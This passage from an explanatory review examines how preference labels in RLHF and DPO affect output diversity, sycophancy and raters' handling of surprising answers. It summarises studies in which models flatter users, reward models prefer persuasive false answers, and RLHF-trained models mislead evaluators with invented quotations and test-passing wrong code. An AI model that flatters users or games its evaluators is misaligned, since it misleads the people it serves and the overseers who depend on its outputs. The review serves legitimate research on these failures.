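Liu attributes the loss to DPO rather than imitation training, mainly because of how often a model's answers to a question were all worded similarly. The test drew ten answers to each of 200 factual questions and grouped those with similar wording. In the Zephyr family, all ten answers fell into one group for none of the questions with the base model, three (1.5 percent) after imitation training and eight (4.0 percent) after DPO. But the average number of groups per question fell from 9.28 to 8.63 and then to 8.01, so by this measure the two stages contributed about equally.

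Liu, who grouped answers by wording, found almost no lasting loss of variety in Tulu 3, another open family. The 8-billion-parameter base model produced 9.46 groups and the finished assistant 9.31. But when Zhang and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 models continue poems, diversity of meaning fell from 45.4 percent to 20.8 percent after imitation training and 10.8 percent after DPO. The two studies used different models, tasks and measures. Liu's measure would miss a loss of variety in meaning if the wording still varied. Karouzos and colleagues found such a loss in stories by the Think version of Olmo 3, where a score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while one for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

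*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) found that the number of functionally different answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct held steady or rose during further preference training. However, Meta had already preference-trained that model, so it may have had little variety left to lose.

### How much the labels can explain

For the studies that report a figure for each stage, the last column gives DPO's approximate share of the total drop from the base model to the end of DPO.

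| Study | Models and measure | Base model | After imitation | After DPO | DPO's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Tulu 3 70B, meaning of poems (%) | 45.4 | 20.8 | 10.8 | 29% |
| *I've Seen How This Goes* | OLMo 2 7B, surprise left after other answers | 0.481 | 0.329 | 0.286 | 22% |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Olmo 3 Think, meaning (% of base) | 100 | 38 | 34 | 6% |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Olmo 3 Instruct, meaning (% of base) | 100 | 62 | 39 | 38% |
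| Liu | Zephyr 7B, groups among ten answers | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 | 49% |

DPO accounts for less than half of the diversity loss in every row, though measuring the loss by subtraction makes DPO's effect look smaller than a proportional measure might. In the Tulu 3 poems, DPO removed about half of the diversity left after imitation training, nearly the same proportion that imitation training had removed from the base model.

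Typicality bias can account for only part of DPO's share of the narrowing. The labels also reflect preferences for correctness, structure and tone, and the DPO algorithm may narrow output by itself. Some of the narrowing comes from removing mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among correct answers alone to separate out this effect. In one set of programming problems, less than 10 percent of the total loss of diversity remained, but in a test of following precise instructions, 83 percent did. In creative writing, which has no correct answers, an AI judge preferred the finished Olmo 3 models' stories to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time, even though the stories had become much more alike.

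These experiments also provide little evidence about human raters, because GPT-4 labeled Zephyr's preference data and the Olmo 3 pairs also relied on models. A preference for typical text in such data could come from the AI judge.

However, preference labels can affect a model before DPO begins. The Instruct version of Olmo 3 imitated answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had already trained on preferences. If those preferences had narrowed OpenAI's models, Olmo 3 would have picked up the narrowness by imitation, and it would appear under the wrong stage in the table. Preference labels seem to directly cause less than half of the narrowing in most of these models, but how much they cause indirectly is unknown. None of these studies isolated typicality bias, which would require training copies of one imitation-trained model on sets of labels that differ only in how strongly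 they favor typical text.

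## Do raters prefer answers that agree with them?

A rater who already likes the café plan may choose the answer that congratulates the user for that reason alone, and a reward model fitted to many such choices would learn to score agreement highly. This common explanation of sycophancy is hard to test because users are often right, and in those cases the answer that agrees with them is also the better one.

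### Early evidence from HH-RLHF

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, made the first detailed attempt. They took 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude assistants. Crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful answer in each pair. GPT-4 then compared the two answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite, or closer to the beliefs that the user had stated or implied. Each feature φᵢ was +1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if answer B did, and 0 if they were similar. The researchers fitted a weight αᵢ for each feature:

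P(A over B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …))]

This model uses the Bradley-Terry formula with a sum of named features in place of the score gap. It predicted 71.3 percent of the labels held back for testing, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

No single feature had a large effect, and the most any feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen was about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest features, though an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen. Agreement had a slight advantage in the ranking because the researchers combined the effects of two features, agreement with stated views and agreement with implied ones.

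The agreement feature is also too broad. GPT-4 labeled which answer agreed better with the user, whether or not the user was right, and the user's "preferences" can include a harmless wish for a short reply. The regression adjusts for truthfulness, but only as well as GPT-4 could detect it.

The regression describes only the labels, so Sharma and colleagues used best-of-N sampling, drawing N answers and keeping the one that scores highest, to find out what a reward model favored. They drew 32 answers to each prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 and used the reward model behind Claude 2 to pick the best of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 32. If the reward model favored sycophancy, picking from more answers should have produced more of it.

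Two kinds of sycophancy instead became less common when the reward model had more answers to choose from. The answer it chose was less influenced by a user's guess on a factual question, and less likely to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But the reward model could have done better, because it consistently picked less sycophantic answers when the researchers put a request for truthful answers at the start of each conversation.

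Reinforcement learning also had mixed effects on sycophancy. During this training, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes about poems and to tailor its feedback on a text to whether the user liked it. An older model trained with a different reward model also tailored its feedback more and deferred more to users' guesses, but showed no clear trend in repeating their mistakes. Sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues think that base training and imitation training probably contributed. They also cited a test in which people sometimes chose a persuasive defense of a misconception over a correction, and concluded that human preferences explain part of sycophancy.

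### Agreement with true and false claims

A better test would separate warranted from unwarranted agreement with the user. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, did this for HH-RLHF, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, in which annotators from five countries each chose the best of four answers. They kept only the 41,783 prompts in which the user made a claim. An AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, labeled each claim as valid, invalid, contested or one of four other types, and rated each answer's agreement from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (an explicit endorsement).

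The main measure is a margin, calculated as the share of pairs in which the chosen answer agreed with the user more than the rejected one did, minus the share in which it agreed less. Suppose ten people each compare a congratulation with a warning about a plan. In four pairs the chosen answer agrees more with the user, in two it agrees less, and in the other four both answers get the same agreement score. The margin is 40 percent minus 20 percent, or 20 points. If raters ignored agreement, and agreement were unrelated to quality, the margin would be about zero.

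| Dataset | Chosen answer agreed more | Same | Chosen answer agreed less | Margin | Share choosing the more agreeable answer, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

The last column, calculated from the others, shows that when one answer was more agreeable, raters in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena chose it 59 percent of the time. These two datasets differ only in how often the answers tied. In Community Alignment, raters were close to indifferent.

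These margins are not adjusted for truthfulness, tone or anything else that makes an answer better. The judge is also unreliable on single pairs of answers. Two other AI judges often disagreed with it about which answer was more agreeable, although all three found a positive margin in every dataset. Random errors in its judgments push the margins toward zero, so the true margins may be somewhat larger.

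Splitting the margins by type of claim shows whether raters rewarded agreement where the user was wrong.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about morals or other people | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or other people | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

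In one of the researchers' examples of a moral case, a landlord ignored mold until a tenant's daughter fell ill, and the tenant now plans to use several accounts to ruin the landlord's ratings. A sycophantic reply goes along with the plan, while a better one sympathizes but distinguishes an honest review from a campaign of fake ones.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often largest where agreement is appropriate. HH-RLHF mostly fits this, since its margin is large for valid claims and small for invalid moral ones. Chatbot Arena does not, because its largest margin in the table is for invalid moral claims, where agreement is least appropriate, and its next largest is for contested ones.

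The figures for single groups are less certain than the overall margins. Some groups may contain little more than 100 comparisons, where the sampling error is about plus or minus 14 points. The +23.4 is large enough to be a real preference, but the −2.3 may be due to chance. The grouping is also rough, because a prompt with several claims takes the label of its worst one. A prompt that combines a reasonable moral complaint with a false statement about the law could therefore count as an invalid moral claim.

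A stricter measure counts only clear failures, where an answer accepts a claim it should have challenged. Chosen answers did this slightly more often than rejected ones, by 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. Chosen answers were also less likely to contradict a user who was right, by 2.5, 4.1 and 0.7 points respectively. In Chatbot Arena, voters' dislike of unwarranted contradiction had about twice the effect of their liking for unwarranted agreement.

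Sharma and colleagues ran their regression on HH-RLHF, where Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that much of the preferred agreement was with valid claims. The regression result may therefore partly reflect crowdworkers rewarding answers that agreed with users who were right.

### Why the datasets differ

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the raters' roles explain part of the difference among the three groups. Crowdworkers for HH-RLHF played the part of a user, so they may not have believed the claims in their prompts. Chatbot Arena's voters asked their own questions, and many presumably held the views they expressed. The Community Alignment annotators took part in a project designed to study differences in values, which may have encouraged them to think about what a good answer should do.

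Another result from Chatbot Arena fits this explanation. The researchers labeled how open each user seemed to disagreement. When the user seemed closed to it and the claim was valid, the margin in favor of agreement was 21.8 points. When the user invited criticism and the claim was invalid, the margin was −3.5, so these voters slightly preferred to be corrected. Chatbot Arena voters also favored agreement more in high-stakes conversations, where the margin was 16.3 points, than in low-stakes ones, where it was 7.8. In HH-RLHF, the margin was smaller when the stakes were high, at 2.9 points compared with 12.5.

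But the datasets differ in other ways. About 30 percent of the Community Alignment prompts involve morals or other people, compared with 13 percent in HH-RLHF, and Chatbot Arena has the most users who seem closed to disagreement. Language does not seem to matter much, since the margin in the English part of Community Alignment was only +0.7. Nationality may matter more. Among annotators in the United States, the margin for invalid factual claims was +10.1, though from only 375 comparisons. To isolate the rater's role, researchers would have to show the same pairs to people who hold the view in question and people who do not.

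### How agreement with true claims can spread

Even if raters prefer agreement only when the user's claim is true, a reward model may learn to reward it everywhere. Suppose a dataset has 100 prompts, 90 with a true claim and 10 with a false one. Each prompt has two answers, one that agrees with the claim and one that disagrees, and raters always pick the accurate one. A reward model that cannot distinguish true claims from false ones fits these labels best by always scoring the agreeing answer 2.2 points higher, which corresponds to a 90 percent chance of being chosen under the Bradley-Terry formula. It then also rewards agreement with the 10 false claims, even though raters always preferred disagreement there.

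A reward model that recognizes the false claims can avoid this error, and one with more knowledge will recognize more of them. But many claims in requests for advice concern the user's own life. Nothing in the prompt shows whether the café owner is a reliable friend, so a reward model may score answers by how often raters preferred agreement in similar conversations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise the possibility of such a general association between agreement and reward, but they examined only labels and did not train a model on them.

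### Sympathy and hedging

An assistant can also please a user without endorsing any claim. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) define social sycophancy as protecting a user's self-image too much. They looked for three forms of it in preference data: reassuring users about their feelings (validation), hedging where clear guidance is possible (indirectness), and accepting users' premises without question (framing). In the café case, an answer might call the user's excitement natural, suggest that the user "might consider" the rent, or plan the move without asking whether the café makes money.

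The researchers collected pairs of answers to 1,445 requests for advice from three preference datasets. Preferred answers contained validation more often than rejected ones (38 percent versus 33 percent) and were more often indirect (58 percent versus 54 percent). In 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, the differences were 5 percent versus 4 percent for validation and 47 percent versus 41 percent for indirectness. The rates for framing did not differ significantly in either sample. People seem to have supplied most of the preference labels for the advice requests. In an earlier version of the study, *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), about two-thirds of the requests came from PRISM and only 7 percent from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled.

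These differences are small compared with the gap between assistants and people. On a separate set of requests for advice, 11 assistants validated the user in 72 percent of answers, while human advisers, mostly Reddit users, did so in 22 percent. The assistants were indirect in 84 percent of answers and the people in 21 percent. The assistants accepted the user's framing in 88 percent and the people in 60 percent.

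Training could enlarge a five-point preference for validation, as it can enlarge a preference for typical wording. But the labels show no preference for accepting users' premises, so something other than training on them probably explains why assistants accept premises so readily. This matters for the café user, because the main danger there is that the assistant won't question the user's premise.

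The researchers also gave assistants both sides of the same quarrel, each told in the first person. On average, the assistants told both parties they were not in the wrong in 48 percent of cases. A fixed moral view, even an unusual one, cannot explain this result, because it would favor the same party regardless of who told the story.

### How users rate flattering advice

Preference datasets record choices between answers that models happened to write, but experiments can randomly assign people to flattering or critical advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three such experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, 804 and 801 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either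 took the poster's side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

People who received flattery rated themselves more in the right in the conflict, by 2.07, 1.55 and 1.03 points on a seven-point scale in the three experiments. They were also less willing to apologize, make amends or change their own behavior, by 1.34, 1.04 and 0.49 points. These judgments did not differ significantly with the reply's tone (warm or neutral) or with whether people believed a human had written it. The researchers measured intentions, so it is unknown how many participants would have apologized.

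People also rated the flattering advice higher. The preprint, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) released under the same title, gives the figures for the first experiment and the live chat:

| Rating, flattering compared with critical advice | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answer | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the model's competence | +6% | +8% |
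| Trust in the model's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the model again | +13% | +13% |

The percentages are increases in the average rating. In the live chat, the 9 percent gain in quality was about half a point out of seven. Participants did not seem to notice the flattery, since they called the model objective or fair about equally often in both groups.

The experiments compared affirming advice with critical advice and had no neutral condition. In the live chat, the researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. They had asked participants for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have behaved well and had good reason to rate the critical version lower. The imagined disputes avoid this problem because the forum had already found the writer at fault,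 but there the participants were judging advice about someone else's quarrel. A third group with a balanced adviser would show whether people raise their ratings for flattery or mainly lower them for blame.

Each participant also saw only one kind of advice, so the ratings are more like thumbs-up feedback than a choice between two answers. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o used thumbs-up data, and OpenAI withdrew the update for sycophancy.

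### Agreement caused by a user profile

How much an assistant agrees can depend on facts about the user as well as on labels. Many assistants store such facts and add them to later conversations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the effect with 14 models and 3,298 messages, each written in the voice of an invented person and designed to elicit agreement. When a one-paragraph profile of that person came directly before the message, the rate of inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 percentage points, from about 22 to 29 percent. The rate rose in every model, with increases ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini.

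A profile of a different person made little difference, so the presence of a profile alone was not the cause. Long conversations with personal content raised the rate by 1.7 to 2.6 points even without a profile, while an equally long one about mathematics, science and coding lowered it by 1.5. The researchers expect smaller effects in ordinary use, because the invented people state their views more clearly than real users do and the messages were written to match the profiles. None of the messages contained a valid claim, so the test cannot show whether a profile also makes a model agree more with users who are right.

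The models' weights were the same with and without the profile, so new labels cannot explain the increase. Training on earlier labels may still have made the models adapt to whatever information they have about a user. The experiment cannot rule this out, since it did not compare models with different preference training.

### Does human feedback teach flattery?

The strong version of the explanation is that people generally like agreement, so training on their feedback makes a model flatter them. The small margins do not refute this, because training can enlarge them. At the exact optimum with β at 0.1, a 59 percent preference for the more agreeable answer would multiply the odds that the model writes it by about 35, and even the slight preference in Community Alignment would multiply them by 2.7. Real training would have a smaller effect, but it could still be visible.

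A more serious problem for the strong version is that raters' preferences change with the claim and the setting. People who invited criticism of a false claim in Chatbot Arena did not favor answers that agreed with it, and Community Alignment annotators barely favored agreement. The reward model behind Claude 2, trained partly on HH-RLHF, selected against two kinds of sycophancy in the best-of-N test. If human feedback taught flattery in general, all three results should have gone the other way.

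The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that raters favor unwarranted agreement in some settings, especially when they hold the view in question and do not want to hear otherwise. The moral claims in Chatbot Arena and the ratings of flattering advice both support this claim, but only indirectly, because neither study trained an assistant on the labels it examined. If this claim is right, the café user is more likely to vote for the congratulation than an annotator with no stake in the café would be, even when both read the same two answers.

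## What happens to surprising but correct answers

Raters who rely on expectation instead of checking can make two errors. They can reject a correct answer because it is unexpected, as the café user would by dismissing the warning about the rent. They can also accept a wrong answer because it looks right, as the user would by trusting the tidy plan in the congratulatory answer. A rater who picks a wrong answer over a correct one makes both errors at once, and the label does not show which one explains the choice. This matters because raters need a reason to believe a surprising correct answer, but need help finding the flaw in a polished wrong one.

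### Health advice that defies common sense

*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) seems to measure the first error directly. In the experiment, 1,502 adults in the United States read conversations between a fictional patient and an adviser. The survey randomly assigned each participant one type of adviser, either a human nurse, an "AI nurse" specialized in health care, or ChatGPT. One patient asked about eating eggs while trying to lower cholesterol. Another had chest discomfort and asked whether to go to the emergency room.

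About half of the participants read advice that people commonly expect, which was to eat less saturated fat and to seek emergency care immediately for chest discomfort. The others read that full-fat dairy is fine if the patient cuts carbohydrates, and that the chest discomfort calls for managing acid reflux because a heart attack is unlikely in the circumstances.

On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the credibility of the intuitive advice 3.46 on average and the counterintuitive advice 3.12. The gap was 0.20 points for cholesterol and 0.48 for chest discomfort. Participants also rated how strongly they agreed that the patient should follow the advice, on a scale from 1 to 4, and the gaps were 0.16 and 0.41. The effect was about the same whoever gave the advice, and nearly as large as the human nurse's credibility advantage (3.53) over ChatGPT (3.21) and the AI nurse (3.13).

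These differences are modest. The overall credibility gap is about a third of a standard deviation, judging by the reported test statistic. Participants doubted the counterintuitive advice a little more, but most did not dismiss it, and it still scored slightly above 3, which stood for moderate credibility.

The accuracy of the surprising advice is also doubtful. Landrum and colleagues call it accurate, but ChatGPT wrote the conversations, and the researchers, who study communication and information, edited them without reporting a check by clinicians. Guidelines for lowering LDL cholesterol generally recommend replacing saturated fat with unsaturated fat, and full-fat dairy is a major source of saturated fat. Research on dairy and heart disease is more mixed than those guidelines suggest, so the surprising claim about dairy is contestable rather than plainly false. The reflux advice could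 be right for a particular patient, but guidelines recommend urgent assessment for new chest discomfort because symptoms alone cannot rule out a heart attack. Some participants may have rated the advice lower because they knew this.

The experiment had no clearly wrong advice for comparison, so it examined how people evaluate advice, not whether they can tell right advice from wrong. Landrum acknowledged this in an interview with the psychology news site PsyPost, as Dolan (2026) reports in *People trust human nurses more than AI*. The wider gap for chest discomfort is hard to attribute to the stakes because the two scenarios differ in topic as well as risk. The researchers registered their main hypotheses in advance, but not the ones about intuitive advice.

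### When doubt is reasonable

Some distrust of surprising answers makes sense even when the answers are usually right. Suppose a question has two possible answers. A rater gets such questions right 80 percent of the time, a model gets them right 95 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. Over 100 questions, the expected results are:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rater right | 76 | 4 |
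| Rater wrong | 19 | 1 |

The rater and the model disagree on 23 questions, and the model is right on 19 of them (about 83 percent). A rater who knew both accuracies would therefore accept the model's answer whenever it was surprising.

But the rater may not know how good the model is. A rater who thinks it is only 70 percent accurate expects 38 disagreements, with the model right in 14 of them (0.7 × 0.2 × 100) and the rater right in 24 (0.3 × 0.8 × 100). The rater therefore expects the model to be right in only 37 percent of disagreements and rejects its answer. The reasoning is sound, but the estimate of the model's accuracy is too low, so the rater rejects 19 correct answers to avoid 4 mistakes.

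When a question has two possible answers and the rater's errors are independent of the model's, the rater should side with whichever of them is more accurate. A rater who is right 80 percent of the time should therefore change their mind after a disagreement only if they think the model is right more than 80 percent of the time. If they base that estimate on last year's models, it may be too low to change their mind.

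The rater could discover the mistake without being told any correct answers, by checking how often the model agrees with them. If the rater is right 80 percent of the time, a model that is right 70 percent of the time should agree with the rater on 62 questions in 100. The actual model agrees on 77, which implies that it is right 95 percent of the time. This method works only if raters know their own accuracy. A rater who is right 80 percent of the time but believes the figure is 90 would infer from the same 77 agreements that the model is right about 84 percent of the time, and would keep rejecting its surprising answers.

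Developers can reduce such errors by collecting several labels for each pair. If five raters are each right 80 percent of the time and err independently, their majority is right 94 percent of the time, nearly as often as the model. But raters who share a misconception make the same mistake, so a majority vote doesn't correct it. This often happens with surprising correct answers, because what surprises one rater tends to surprise the others.

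The right decision also depends on how harmful each mistake would be. If staying home with a heart attack is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary trip to the emergency room, a person should follow advice to stay home only if it is more than 95 percent likely to be right. If it is 83 percent likely to be right, the person should believe it but still go to the hospital. This may explain part of the wider gap for chest discomfort, at least in the ratings of whether the patient should follow the advice.

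### Overruling an accurate AI

In the example, the rater underestimated the model. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people overruled a model even though they knew its accuracy. Participants read ten short accounts of events such as a car accident or a hospital stay, half of them true and half containing lies. Beside each account they saw a lie-detecting AI's verdict on a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true), and they gave their own verdict on the same scale. The AI was fictitious. Its verdicts were right 54 percent of the time for one group and 89 percent for the other, and each group knew its figure. The analysis covered the 373 participants who passed attention checks, which included recalling the AI's accuracy.

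The researchers measured performance by the chance that a true account gets a higher truthfulness score than a false one, so guessing would score 0.5. The accurate AI scored 0.90 alone, and the people who saw its verdicts scored 0.76. With the inaccurate AI, people scored 0.57, which was not significantly better than the AI's own 0.54. Loconte and colleagues also cite a 2021 experiment by Bennett Kleinberg and Bruno Verschuere, in which an algorithm was right 69 percent of the time, but accuracy fell to chance once people could adjust or overrule its judgments.

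People resisted the AI's verdict most when it called an account a lie. They moved those verdicts toward true by an average of 19 points out of 100, compared with 5 points toward a lie when the AI called an account true. Loconte and colleagues suggest that accusations are unexpected because people normally assume others are honest, and that people know a false accusation can do social harm.

Overconfidence probably contributed as well. Untrained people detect lies at about the level of chance, so when they disagree with an AI that is right 89 percent of the time, the AI is still right about 89 percent of the time. Yet participants with the accurate AI rated themselves 5.95 on a scale from 1 (the algorithm is better) to 10 (they are better). Participants who rated themselves higher also departed further from the AI's verdicts, with a correlation of 0.34 across both groups.

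The evidence that people reject *confident* accusations, as the paper's title says, is weaker than the evidence for the drop in performance. A person who ignored the AI and always left the slider at zero would depart by 5 points from a verdict of −5 and by 45 points from one of −45. Departures can therefore grow with the AI's confidence even if that confidence affects no one. The researchers also assigned confidence levels at random, so confident verdicts were right no more often than less confident ones, and participants had no reason to give them extra weight.

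### Corrections of common misconceptions

Sharma and colleagues ran the test closest to preference labeling. They collected 266 misconceptions, about half from the TruthfulQA question set and a podcast that debunks health fads, and the rest from GPT-4. In each prompt, a user states the misconception and asks for a comment. The researchers prepared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive answer that agrees with the user. They sorted the misconceptions into eight difficulty levels based on the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true.

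They first scored the answers with the reward model behind Claude 2. It ranked the persuasive agreement above the bare correction for 95 percent of the misconceptions. The explained correction usually outscored the agreement, and even at the hardest level it scored lower only 45 percent of the time. Explaining a correction therefore seems to help it a great deal, although the explained corrections were also longer, and a model rather than a person had written them.

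Five crowdworkers, who could not search the internet, then chose between the explained correction and the persuasive agreement in each pair. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers had not stated the misconception, so they had less reason to defend it than a real user would.

A worker who chose the false answer may have shared the misconception and found the correction implausible, or may have had no opinion and found the false answer better argued. The results don't distinguish these two errors, because nobody asked the workers beforehand what they believed. The comparison was also unequal. Each false answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 that a model wrote under instructions to be sycophantic, so it was better argued than an ordinary assistant's mistakes would usually be.

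In a final test, Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of 4,096 answers from the model instructed to be sycophantic. For the hardest misconceptions, it picked a sycophantic answer about 75 percent of the time. A perfect judge would have done so only about 25 percent of the time, when none of the answers was truthful. So for about half of these misconceptions, the reward model scored a false answer higher than an available truthful one.

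### Wrong answers that look right

A confident tone can make mistakes harder to see. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed several models to write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides either with authority or with caution and uncertainty. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the texts, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive the texts sounded. The researchers marked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates.

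Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers. Crowdworkers also reported more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. Crowdworkers therefore gave accurate answers less credit when the tone was hesitant. A café warning would lose credit in the same way if it said the rent "might be a concern" instead of stating that the rent takes 45 percent of sales.

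The researchers knew what they were testing, so their own marks are not an independent standard. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, but this cannot explain why crowdworkers saw more errors in them.

In a separate set of 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each type of error lowered an answer's quality score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Assertiveness and quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68. Sounding assertive may have raised the quality ratings, or good answers may sound more assured. The researchers also found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models at the same rated quality. They call this finding preliminary, and because it rests on a single RLHF model, another difference in that model's training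 could explain it.

When a model gives a textbook solution to an unusual problem, the answer can be wrong but look right to a student who remembers the textbook. Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction*, asked 24 students who had taken a course in digital circuits to compare answers from GPT, Claude and Gemini models to ten problems. On the first seven, no model matched the official solution, yet 68 percent of the students' judgments marked a wrong answer as correct. The models had often given the standard textbook circuit instead of working through the unusual one in the diagram. However, the sample is small, the students knew which model had written each answer, and an AI judge checked the answers against the official solutions. The study also did not compare textbook-like mistakes with other mistakes, so it cannot show that familiarity misled the students.

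People do not always rate an answer lower because it contains new information. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 1,092 Americans name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. The model argued for the theory with some participants and against it with the others. Belief rose by 13.7 points out of 100 in the first group and fell by 12.1 in the second. The first group also rated the model's arguments as stronger (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5) and reported learning more new information (6.15 versus 5.14 out of 10).

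Costello and colleagues suggest that people may value claims that violate their expectations. But participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so a model that argued for one was also supporting a suspicion they already had. Either way, many people cannot spot a well-argued falsehood in a short conversation. True arguments had one advantage. Of the people who heard the case against a theory, 16 percent changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 8 percent of those who heard the case for it. After a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell below its original level.

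### Does RLHF make mistakes harder to catch?

If raters accept mistakes that look right, training on their approval could teach a model to make its mistakes more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this by having people check a model's answers from before and after RLHF. In one task, the model answered two-option questions about long stories and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers checked these answers, with three minutes per question and access to the story. In the other task, the model wrote short programs. Ten engineering and computer science students checked these, with ten minutes per program and the ability to run their own tests. All the evaluators earned more for correct judgments.

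The researchers used two reward models for the stories, one trained on human judgments of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. No large set of human judgments existed for the programs, so the researchers rewarded each program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This imitated the evaluators, who in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests.

RLHF raised the share of answers that evaluators approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share that was correct barely changed. The main result is the false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted:

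| Task and source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only for questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the increase. Evaluators did not try less hard either, since they used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after RLHF and spent slightly longer on the programs after RLHF.

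Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After training, it argued consistently and cited invented quotations and statistics that evaluators found convincing. Its programs were harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test that an evaluator wrote. When the researchers instead rewarded the model for true correctness, its wrong answers misled people far less often, so the flaw was in the reward rather than in reinforcement learning itself.

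### The dispute over the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the story experiment had given the model almost no chance to be right. The software cut the stories, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, to a few hundred tokens each. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that about 87 percent of the shortened ones no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the options and the argument, not the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it. When they reran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter about 98 percent of the time, whatever the question.

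They then changed the setup for the reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. They gave the whole story to both models, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose during RLHF from 49 to 72 percent, whereas in the original setup it had fallen from about 52 to 50. With the new model and prompts but without the full stories, accuracy stayed close to chance.

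This comparison shows that the missing text prevented the model from learning to answer correctly. It does not fully support the critique, which attributes the whole problem to missing information. In the original run, the reward rose while accuracy fell. That pattern disappeared once the researchers changed the model and the prompts, even when the stories were still cut, so one of those changes must also have mattered. Chandna and colleagues could not afford the extra run that would have shown which.

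The original team replied that the flaws in the reward were deliberate. They argued that a person with limited time cannot check a long text either, so a reward model without the text represents a realistic rater. They also said that training software often shortens long inputs, and that they had never instructed the model to deceive anyone or rewarded it for deception as such. Chandna and colleagues object that the published paper does not mention these restrictions, which they think suggests the restrictions were bugs.

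The reply is only partly convincing. The evaluators in the study had three minutes with the story and could look up a suspicious quotation. The reward model could not look up anything, so it was a much weaker judge than the people it was meant to represent. But for some advice, raters cannot check the facts either. The people who label the café answers cannot find out whether the friend is reliable, so training on their labels could reward a confident statement about the friend whether or not it is true.

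The critique also does not repeat the main measurement, because Chandna and colleagues ran no new study with human evaluators. They showed that a better setup produces fewer wrong answers, but not that the remaining ones are easier to catch. Their model was still wrong on 28 percent of the questions, and nobody knows how often people would have accepted those answers. They also did not rerun the story experiment with the other reward model, although it was missing the same information.

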